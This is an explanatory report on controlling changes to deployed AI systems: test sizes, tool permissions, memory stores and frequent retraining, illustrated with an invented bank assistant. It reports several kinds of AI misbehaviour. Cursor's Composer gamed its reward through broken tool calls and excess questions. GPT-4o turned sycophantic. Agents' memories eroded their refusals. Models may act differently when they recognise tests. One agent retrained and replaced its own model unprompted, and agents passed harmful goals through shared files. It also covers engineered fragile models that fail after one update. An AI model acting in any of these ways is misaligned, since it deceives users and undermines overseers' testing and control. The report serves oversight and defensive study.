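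Publishing prompts helps outsiders check a company's account. Later in July, xAI changed the prompt because Grok had been searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could point to the line xAI had added. But he found that the line about offending people was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

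Few companies publish even this much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none. Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, though the published text omits descriptions of some tools. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed xAI's collection about a year after the company created it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report to the regulator, but the report need not be public.

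### How many test cases are enough

Twelve complaints were enough to expose the bank's faulty draft because its effect was so large. To show that a failure is rare takes far more. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be 5% or less, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a rate of 0.1%, *n* is 2,995. If the assistant answers about 3,000 test complaints without a wrong refund, the bank can be 95% confident that the assistant will make fewer than one wrong refund a day on average.

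To compare two versions, the bank needs enough cases to separate a real change from chance. With failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for each version is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm, whether an apparent improvement or a decline, to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or 2,300, cases per version.

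| What the bank wants to show | Test complaints needed |
|---|---|
| Wrong refunds are below 1%, with none seen | 299 |
| Wrong refunds are below 0.1%, with none seen | 2,995 |
| Wrong refunds are below 0.1%, with one seen | About 4,700 |
| Wrong refunds have risen from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 per version |
| Referrals to staff have fallen from 30% to 27% | About 3,600 per version |
| Referrals to staff have fallen from 30% to 29% | About 33,000 per version |

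Under the bank's change plan, no edit may reduce referrals by more than one percentage point, but the last row shows that a test with 1,000 cases can't reliably measure a change that small. The plan's three-point limit on the total change since the approved version is much more practical.

The bank can save some work by giving both versions the same complaints, so that differences between easy and hard cases largely cancel out. If the new version repeats every old mistake and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 shared cases are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, sharing the cases saves no work.

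The bank could also use fewer cases if it accepted more false alarms. Under the plan's limit of ten wrong refunds in 1,000 cases, a version with a true rate of 2% would fail about 99% of the time. But a version with a true rate of exactly 1% would also fail 42% of the time. Staff who see good edits fail that often will be tempted to rerun the test until the edits pass, so the bank should keep the result of every run.

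The live trial is a much weaker check on small changes. At 50 complaints a day, it would need about a month to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, even with plenty of data on the old version. A week's trial is better at finding unexpected failures. If staff check all 350 replies, they have a 97% chance of seeing a given failure at least once if it affects 1% of complaints.

Testing each of the 260 yearly edits on 2,300 complaints would require 598,000 test replies from the new versions alone, more than the 365,000 real complaints. The bank could cut this to about 120,000 by releasing edits in weekly batches, but if a batch failed, staff would have to test its edits separately to find the cause.

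### Failures that fixed cases miss

Even 3,000 clean results are evidence only about complaints like the ones in the test. The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of what the assistant will face, and an edit can make that untrue. If customers learn that the assistant pays quickly for double charges, more of them will report charges that never happened, but the fixed test set will still contain five such reports in every 1,000.

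An employee who sees the failed cases can also reword the instructions until those cases pass, without fixing the general problem. The bank should hide some test cases from the people who write edits and regularly replace part of the test set with recent complaints. Staff should also add any failure that occurs in use, as xAI did in effect when it simulated the offending threads. This protects against a repeat of the same failure but may do little to prevent different ones.

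Choosing cases to estimate a failure rate is also different from choosing them to find failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tried 14 ways of selecting a smaller set of tests on ten benchmarks for AI agents, and none was best for both purposes. Using a fifth of the tasks, one method that sorts tasks into categories estimated the success rate most accurately on five of the ten benchmarks. The bank would do better with two sets: a random sample of complaints for measuring rates, and a collection of awkward ones for finding failures, including new cases the reviewer writes for each edit.

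### Tools and permissions

New test cases matter most when the bank connects a new tool. Suppose it adds one that credits a customer's account, so that the assistant can cancel unfair fees. The refund tool still has its £200 cap, and each tool passes its own tests. But the assistant can now give the same customer a £200 refund and a £200 credit for one complaint. No old test case covers this because it used to be impossible.

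In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found the conditions for this problem in most of the 157 open-source agent projects they reviewed. In 152 of them, the agent had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. In 127, plug-ins or similar extensions could give the agent new powers. Although 87.3% of the projects had ordinary software tests, only 5.1% had tests that try to manipulate the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The researchers were looking for places that need review, and did not confirm that any could be exploited.

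The safest response is to grant as little access as the task needs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It describes each level of autonomy by the tools an agent can use to read information, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. It also separates permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. Evidence that these agents work was fairly strong for looking things up and diagnosing faults, but much less complete for making changes.

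The invented bank could let a new tool read accounts first, then draft refunds for staff to send, and only later pay small amounts itself. The payment software should enforce the £200 cap on payments, because a persuasive customer may talk the assistant out of following a limit written only in its instruction file. The software can also apply one limit to refunds and credits combined, which would fix the problem with the two tools. Larger payments might require a person's approval.

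A tool can also change after the bank has tested it. A model learns what a tool does from a written description, so a supplier that rewrites the description has in effect edited the assistant's prompt. The bank should lock the version of each tool, including its description, and put every update through the same steps as an instruction edit. It can't lock the version of a service that runs on the supplier's computers, but software can compare the description with a saved copy each day and send the service a few requests with known answers. If the description or the answers have changed, the bank should disconnect the tool until staff have tested it again.

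It also helps to change instructions and tools separately. *CASPER* (2026) tried two prompt changes on a coding agent. One lowered its success rate from 56.4% to 50.6%. The other raised it from 37.8% to 62.4% but also replaced typed commands with tool calls, so the improvement can't be credited to the wording alone. If the bank tests the new tool with the old instructions as far as it can, and then edits the instructions, it will have a better idea of which change to undo.

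Retesting gets harder as the bank adds tools, because it has to consider combinations of tools as well as each tool by itself. Five tools make 10 pairs, and ten tools make 45. Removing a rarely used tool therefore saves more testing than it might seem to, and it also removes one way the assistant could do harm.

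## Controlling what a system stores in memory

The invented bank's complaint assistant writes about 200 notes a day while it works, and no colleague reads them first, as one would with an instruction edit, whose author could also explain it. The bank therefore has to control the assistant's memory store with rules about what it may save, which complaints a note can affect and how long the note lasts. The bank needs these rules even if nobody tries to mislead the assistant, because researchers have found that agents can get worse just by accumulating experience.

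### How current memory stores work

Products differ in who decides what to save. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that the company began releasing in June 2026. A background process goes through a user's past chats and writes memories without being asked. It also updates them, so that a planned trip to Singapore later becomes a past one. Users can read and correct a summary, but it doesn't necessarily include every memory, according to an OpenAI FAQ cited in a reply to chiemi_baba's question *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* on the company's forum.

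In GitHub Copilot, a set of coding agents, the agent decides what to store. GitHub (2026) gave it a tool for saving facts that are likely to matter in later tasks, along with a reason and citations of the code that supports each one. When a session starts, software adds the most recent facts about the project to the prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to check a fact's citations before relying on it. According to GitHub's current documentation, everyone who uses Copilot's memory on a project shares the facts about it, while personal preferences apply only to one user. Users originally had to turn the feature on, but GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that individual subscribers would have it unless they turned it off.

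Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a simpler design for companies that build their own agents. Each store is a folder of text files, which the agent opens and edits like any other files. The company decides whether a store serves one user, a team or everyone, and whether the agent can write to it or only read it. A store holds up to 2,000 files, so the invented assistant would fill one in ten days if it saved every note as a separate file.

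Saving a correct note doesn't guarantee a correct reply in any of these designs. Qiu lists four ways stored information can fail: the system can't reach it, a summary distorts it, the search leaves it out, or the model receives it and doesn't use it.

### Agents that got worse with experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on real software problems for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba. Before it had any saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had tampered with the strategies. The baseline agent had no stored text, so part of the effect might come from putting any long coding advice in the prompt. Even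 so, testing the agent before it saved strategies would not have predicted how it behaved with them.

Another of their experiments is closer to the bank's situation. The researchers ran a customer-service agent built on an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 rounds with simulated customers and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently paid an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The invented assistant handles sixty complaints in about an hour and a half, so a weekly test could find a change like this several days late.

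Ten test requests are too few to estimate how often this would happen. Shao and colleagues also tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. For each case, they wrote a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then made a request that the shortcut didn't suit. In one case, a medical agent that had earned good feedback by reassuring people told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models acted against the interests of the user or the company in an average of 71.8% of cases with the histories, and in none without them. The researchers chose the histories to be misleading, so ordinary use should produce a lower rate. Instructing the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%, which is still far too high for a bank.

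An agent's accuracy can also decline even if it learns only from correct material. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Each puzzle shows how a few coloured grids change, and the solver must work out the rule. The model went through the puzzles repeatedly, receiving the correct solutions and updating its stored lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of them. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set in a single update, it still solved all 19.

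When researchers choose puzzles that a model has already solved, its accuracy is likely to fall somewhat by chance. But Zhang and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles, and accuracy fell from 55.1% after one round of lessons to 38.5% after ten. Both measurements came after the puzzles had been chosen, so the choice can't explain the difference.

Newer models with full control over their own memory usually improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, reached 80% and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its improvement, rising from 40% to 58% and ending at 48%.

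The main cause was repeated rewriting. The models merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could do to its memory.

| How the model updated its memory | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
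| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote one | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

This suggests that the bank should let its assistant look up similar past complaints instead of maintaining a list of general lessons. But past complaints contain names and account details, which the bank would have to remove before using one customer's complaint to answer another's. The records also keep growing. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need summaries, but recommend writing them selectively and keeping the originals.

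Memory can still be worth having. When GitHub compared its coding agent with and without memory in ordinary use, developers accepted 90% of its proposed changes with memory and 83% without. GitHub also planted false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines, and the agents consistently noticed and corrected them. But a coding agent can check a fact against the current code, while the bank has no such simple way to check a note that a certain card fault "usually" ends in a refund.

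People can also corrupt a memory store deliberately, and *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that most of the models in its tests were vulnerable.

### One false note at the bank

Suppose a customer of the invented bank complains about a late-payment fee. The bank's records show that its app failed that evening, so the assistant correctly refunds the fee. It then saves a note that customers who pay late because of app trouble get the fee back. The note omits the bank's requirement that the records confirm the failure.

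From then on, software adds the note to the prompt whenever a new complaint resembles the old one, which happens in 2% of the 1,000 daily complaints. An employee notices the error after 14 days, when the note has affected

0.02 × 1,000 × 14 = 280

decisions. Many of these customers really did experience an app failure. If 60 did not, the note has raised the rate of wrong refunds by about 0.4 percentage points, perhaps from 0.5% to 0.9%. That is below the 1% at which the bank's change plan requires a rollback, so no alarm would have gone off.

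The bank can identify the 280 complaints only if it logged which notes the software retrieved for each one. Staff could then review them in about 23 hours, at five minutes each. Without the log, they would have to review 14,000 complaints, which would take nearly 1,200 hours. They could search for the word "app", but would miss customers who wrote that they "couldn't log in".

Some designs make this log easier to keep or more useful than others. Anthropic's system records every file the agent reads in each session, so a company can build the log from those records. If a system puts the latest notes into every prompt, as Copilot does, the log would list the false note for all 14,000 complaints. The bank would then have to rerun complaints with and without the note to find out which decisions the note had changed.

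The error may also have spread to other notes. The assistant saves a note after one complaint in five, so the 280 complaints will have produced about 56 new notes. One of them might record that a particular customer is entitled to fee refunds. *MemEvoBench* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that agents tend to follow stored experience, so that one error leads to others. The bank should therefore record which notes were in the prompt whenever the assistant wrote a new one. Staff could then trace the notes that derived from the false one, directly or indirectly, and the complaints they affected.

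### Choosing the controls

Approving every note would be a full-time job. But if 190 of the 200 notes each concern a single customer, the bank can require approval only for the ten that would affect everyone, and a reviewer can spend five minutes on each. The reviewer has to be able to see which kind of note they are approving. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced that the request for permission to save a memory now states whether it will be private or shared. Even so, people who see many harmless requests may stop reading them.

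Separating notes by customer would have confined the false note about late fees to the customer whose complaint produced it. It also protects privacy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues with simulated users, in which a search of a combined store returned one user's entries to another. Any one of three changes prevented this: dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result. But with separate notes, the assistant can't use what it learns from one customer to help another, so it may investigate the same faulty card reader many times.

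The bank can keep some of that benefit by giving the assistant a shared store that it can read but not change. Anthropic recommends read-only access for shared reference material. The assistant can queue lessons that seem to apply to everyone, and an employee can decide whether to add them to the shared store.

The employee will need a provenance label to make that decision. The label should give the complaint behind the note, the date, the model version, and whether the information came from the customer, the bank's records or the assistant's own inference. An employee who saw that the rule about late fees rested on a single complaint would have good reason to reject it or look up the policy. Labels take little storage, but they don't prove that a note is true. Checking the source adds work to every reply, although GitHub found that its own checks caused no significant delay. GitHub chose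 these checks over a separate service for cleaning up old facts, which would have been complex and expensive and would still have required some checking when a fact was used.

A filter can block some notes before anyone has to read them. The bank could use one to exclude card numbers. It could also exclude customer ratings, since the agent in the refund experiment went wrong by connecting refunds with ratings. Any filter will also reject some useful notes. For example, it may be impossible to summarise a complaint about a rude employee without mentioning how dissatisfied the customer was.

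An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed error can last. Copilot deletes a memory after 28 days without use, but the 28 days can restart whenever an agent successfully checks and uses the memory. Restarting is reasonable when the check compares a fact with the current code. At the bank, a rule based on use alone would preserve the false note indefinitely, because the assistant uses it 20 times a day. The period should start from the last time a person confirmed the note. If every note expired after 28 days, the store would hold about 5,600 notes after a year instead of 73,000, but the assistant would keep asking customers how they prefer to be contacted.

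Different notes therefore need different lifetimes. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) observe that users expect an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, reflect a new policy next week and still have the abilities someone tested last month. They argue that developers shouldn't try to meet all these demands by changing the weights.

Periodic review deals with notes that seemed fine when the assistant saved them. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which a model reads a store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new version with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The process leaves the original unchanged, so people can compare the two and discard the new one. This is safer than rewriting notes in place, but the experiments by Zhang and colleagues are a reason to test the new store before using it. At the bank, 100 sessions would cover only a tenth of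 one day's complaints.

Automatic updating still makes mistakes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for keeping memories current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% on OpenAI's own tests, still about 25 points short of a perfect score.

The invented bank might combine these controls as follows:

| Kind of note | Example | Complaints it can affect | Check before use | Expiry |
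|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Prefers phone calls | That customer's only | Automatic filter | One year after the customer last confirmed it |
| Temporary fact | Card payments failed on Tuesday | All | An employee compares it with the bank's records | 28 days |
| General lesson | This card fault usually ends in a refund | All | An employee reads the source complaints, then software runs the regression test | 90 days after the last approval |

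An employee can add an urgent fact, such as a payment failure, within minutes. A general lesson should wait for the regression test because such a lesson works as a lasting instruction and can change decisions about money.

### Deleting a note and checking the result

Deleting information can be harder than saving it. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that asking an agent to forget a memory in Copilot's online store only lowers that memory's rating. Someone has to go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently. An administrator can also switch off memory for a whole project, which stops Copilot from reading or adding facts but doesn't delete existing ones.

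OpenAI tells users who want to remove a detail from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned the detail, and any copy in the summary, other chats, files or connected apps. Similarly, if the bank deletes the note about late fees but leaves the original complaint unchanged, a later review of past complaints could produce the same false lesson. An employee should add the missing condition to the complaint's record as a correction.

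The bank then has to check that the assistant's behaviour has returned to normal. It can disconnect the payment tool and rerun the 280 affected complaints using the current store without the false note. Using a copy of the store from before the error would leave the 56 later notes untested. If the assistant still offers refunds that the policy doesn't allow, one of those notes probably repeats the mistake. If it offers none, the bank can be 95% confident that it will wrongly refund fewer than about 1.1% of similar complaints.

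All this works only if the bank has kept the history. Anthropic's system saves a new version of a file after every change but may delete older versions after 30 days, so a bank that discovered an error two months later would need its own copies. The bank also can't keep everything forever, since customers may ask it to erase their data. Anthropic's redaction feature is a sensible compromise that removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when.

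### Notes shared between copies

Several copies of the same model run at once to handle the assistant's many complaints. The copies don't ordinarily exchange messages, but what one writes in a shared store can affect all the others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the concern that values, as well as factual errors, could spread this way. It cites Alex Mallen's argument that a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to give later copies the same aim, so dangerous aims could be especially likely to spread. The essay accepts that text has a disadvantage here, because a system can copy its notes much more easily than its weights.

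There is little evidence so far that this happens in ordinary use. In the cases the essay describes, people spread the personas, for example by posting prompts that brought out the same persona in other chats. The survey of memory security cites a more direct experiment by Das and colleagues, who studied agents whose system prompts gave them harmful goals. Even without the memory feature, some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files. So the bank also has to watch any other text that one copy writes and another reads, such as summaries in customers' case files.

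Even so, the bank is better off with notes that its staff can read and delete than with changes to the weights. One bad note affects 280 decisions because it is shared, and the bank can limit sharing while still storing notes as text.

But notes may not stay readable. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay arguing that notes and long prompts can do most of what weight updates would, suggests training models to write better notes by scoring how much the notes help later copies of the model. Its author acknowledges that this could make notes dense and hard to read, since the score rewards usefulness to a model and penalises length. The bank can guard against this by rejecting any shared note that an employee doesn't understand, even if the note improves the assistant's test results.

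The same essay predicts that each new model will inherit its predecessor's notes. Useful lessons would carry over, but so would errors. When the bank's developer releases a new version, the bank should first test it with only the approved shared notes, then add the customers' own notes and test it again. If performance drops only in the second test, the customers' notes are probably the cause, and going back to the old model wouldn't remove them.

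## Checking frequent updates to the weights

The invented bank gets a new version of its rented model about three times a year, which leaves plenty of time to test each one. A developer that trains a model on how people use it can update it much more often. This is still retraining, and each round produces a fixed version that someone could examine. But when the next version is due in a few hours, software has to do most of the checking, as it did in the automated pipelines at Google and Meta.

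### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a program in which people write software with the help of AI agents. It also has its own coding model, Composer, which it began retraining on customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of reinforcement learning (RL) that could produce a new version every five hours:

1. Customers work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
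2. Software turns the customers' reactions into rewards. Cursor keeps the full formula secret, but it includes signs that a user was happy or unhappy with the model's work.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
4. The new version goes through automated tests, including a set of coding tasks called CursorBench.
5. If no score has fallen significantly, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

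The updates are frequent because training works best when the feedback is about the version being trained. Feedback on an older version can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues don't mention anyone reviewing the test results before release, though five hours would leave time for a quick look.

Developers more often train coding models in simulations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. But a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it, and the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model behaves differently when it does.

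Live training brought modest gains. In a comparison among users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures measure customer satisfaction but not the security of the code, since a flawed edit can stay in a program for years if nobody notices the flaw.

Live training also has drawbacks that simulation avoids. A simulation can give the model 16 or 128 attempts at one task and compare them, while a customer's request allows only one. If that attempt goes badly, a real person has to deal with it. Cassano expects the cycle to get longer eventually, because agents will work for hours before a user returns to judge the result. A longer cycle would leave more time for review, but Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, and 50 organisations on a five-hour cycle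 would need 87,600 versions a year.

Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, which has its own Grok models, so it is unclear whether the cycle still runs.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. The model learned to send a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it received no penalty for discarded examples. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

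The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question couldn't. Composer began asking customers to clarify their requests instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor wants it to do this when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer could always do better by asking more questions. The editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the formula.

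Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but if it cheats in live training, customers with work to do will complain, which helps engineers find the fault. This argument is convincing for faults that annoy people, as both of these did, but complaints won't expose a fault that people enjoy.

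### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update with a fault of that kind in April 2025. It made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

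| Check before release | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | These mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide, so they weren't designed to find flattery |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
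| A release test for sycophancy | None existed, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems |

OpenAI chose to release an update with good scores even though a few experts had a bad feeling about it, and later called this "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared to restore the old weights. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

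This failure happened because the people in charge gave too little weight to what the retraining checkpoint turned up, not because updates came too fast. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, experts had spent significant time with each new model, and someone had the authority to refuse an update. If OpenAI had updated the model every five hours, the same mistake would have been harder to undo. Nine or ten more versions would have appeared in the two days before the fault was clear, and about five more during the rollback. Each would have been trained on people's reactions to a flattering model.

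Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, offer some new versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first commitment matters most, because OpenAI already had the warning in April. It's also the hardest to apply to a product like Composer, since experts can't spend significant time with nearly five new versions a day. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well, so the automated tests could easily miss a change in it.

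### How learning from use erodes safety training

Suppose the invented assistant's weights were updated every night to increase customer satisfaction. In one month, 100 customers report a double charge and object when the assistant wants to check the transaction record first. Of these, 95 are telling the truth. If the assistant skips the check and pays, all 100 are satisfied, including the five who lied. Skipping the check therefore always earns a higher reward, and nothing in the feedback identifies the five mistaken payments. The same process can gradually weaken a coding assistant's refusals.

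Safety training can also weaken when the feedback has nothing to do with safety. Oxford AIGI points out that a neural network tends to overwrite old learning, which can include its safety training, as it learns new material. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples can break its safeguards. Overfitting means training a model so hard on a few examples that it fits them too closely, and a careful developer would avoid it.

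Tests of dangerous abilities also go out of date. A coding assistant that learns from security researchers doing legitimate work may get better at breaking into systems. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that reinforcement learning improved Composer's best result from several attempts as well as its average, which suggests that the model gained new abilities, whereas reinforcement learning often only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Worse, a model that keeps learning might come to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. Oxford AIGI raises this only as a possibility, but Cassano's remark about fake environments makes it more plausible. The model would then keep passing regression tests while its ordinary behaviour got worse.

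Oxford AIGI wrote in January 2026 that the weights of leading general models stayed fixed while people used them. Developers collected feedback and used it to train a later version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Little public evidence shows whether this had changed by late 2026, partly because developers reveal little about how often they update their models. Composer, a specialised model that Cursor built on the open model Kimi 2.5, is the clearest documented case of frequent learning from use. Even Composer's weights stayed the same between releases, so two customers using it an hour apart would often have used an identical model.

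Updates may also happen outside any planned cycle. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent, given a routine repair job, retrained and replaced the model it was running on without anyone telling it to.

### What a test can't show about the next update

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bakman and colleagues proved that black-box tests can't establish whether it is safe to train a model a little further on harmless data, even if the current version passes every test. In a black-box test, the tester sees what goes into the model and what comes out, but not the weights.

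They start with a set *O* of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question *x* and an answer *y* that the model must not give. A model *f* with weights *θ* is aligned if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*. One training step on a set of data *V* then changes the weights to

*θ*₊ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*)

Here *L* is the model's error on *V*, ∇*L* gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *α* is the step size. The model is robust if it stays aligned after one such step, whatever the value of *α*. Bakman and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions and for any non-empty *O* and *V*, an aligned model need not be robust. They also proved that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

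A toy model with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input *x* by one weight and then by the other. During training, how much each weight changes depends on the size of the other. Suppose a training step lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before the step | *x* | *x* |
| Weights after the step | 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.999 and 0 |
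| Output after the step | 0.98*x* | 0 |

P and Q give the same answer to every question before the step, but the same small step barely affects P and destroys Q. The proof does this with whole layers of a network. It multiplies one layer by a matrix *A* and the next by the inverse of *A*, which cancels out and leaves every answer unchanged. If the network has enough spare weights, someone can choose *A* so that the next step produces a particular forbidden answer. The number of answers hidden this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units.

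This proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, because *A* is chosen to fit the coming update. The theorem shows that a test done before an update, however thorough, can't be relied on after it. Testing is still useful, since a tester who asked the forbidden question after the update would get the forbidden answer.

Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile versions of two small open models, Llama 3.2 with about three billion weights and Mistral with about seven billion. The training rewarded safe answers from the current weights and harmful answers from the weights that would result after one training step on 32 harmless instructions. They then measured how often each Llama model replied safely to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests.

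| | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| After one step on the same 32 instructions | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| After one step on other instructions from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| After one step on a different collection of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| After one step on maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The fragile Mistral model failed in much the same way. In another test, both fragile models revealed none of a set of supposedly forgotten facts before the update and all of them after it. The method stopped working when the researchers made the training step ten times smaller.

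The ordinary models mostly stayed stable, which is reassuring for a single update. But the ordinary Mistral model's share of safe replies on AdvBench fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after one step on maths problems. Bakman and colleagues count this model as stable, and its scores on the other safety tests changed much less. Still, many drops of that size would be unacceptable in a product that updates several times a day.

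They also tested how much a model can hide by making it memorise random sequences that appeared only after an update. Its capacity grew roughly in line with the number of weights they trained. They present this as an effect of model size, but they varied only the size of a small add-on to one three-billion-weight model.

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether milder versions of this fault arise naturally. For now, the fault is mainly a reason for caution about weights from an unknown source. A company that downloads a model, tests it and then fine-tunes it on its own harmless data should test it again, and should know who trained the original.

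### Testing 1,752 versions a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so a five-hour cycle can produce 1,752 updates. If an automated test wrongly rejects 5% of harmless versions, it will stop about 88 of them a year. That would be manageable if there were only one test. With 20 independent tests, each with the same false-alarm rate, the chance that a harmless version fails at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

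and about 1,120 updates a year would need a second look.

Even a single test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one update in 100 has a serious fault and the test catches 80% of those. Over a year, it would stop 14 faulty versions and about 87 harmless ones, and let three or four faulty ones through. About one alarm in seven would be real, and staff who learn this may stop investigating alarms, like the engineer who ignored most alerts.

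The developer could retest each rejected version on new cases and block it only if it fails again. This cuts false alarms from 88 a year to about four. But the chance that a faulty version fails both tests is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the share of faults that get through rises from 20% to 36%. That may be acceptable for a spelling tool, but a developer whose model can move money should probably pay people to investigate the alarms instead.

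Small losses are a separate problem because they can add up even when each one is acceptable and passes the test. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and every update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the permitted tolerance. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, it refuses 89%. The bank's instruction edits could add up in the same way. The remedy in both cases is to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

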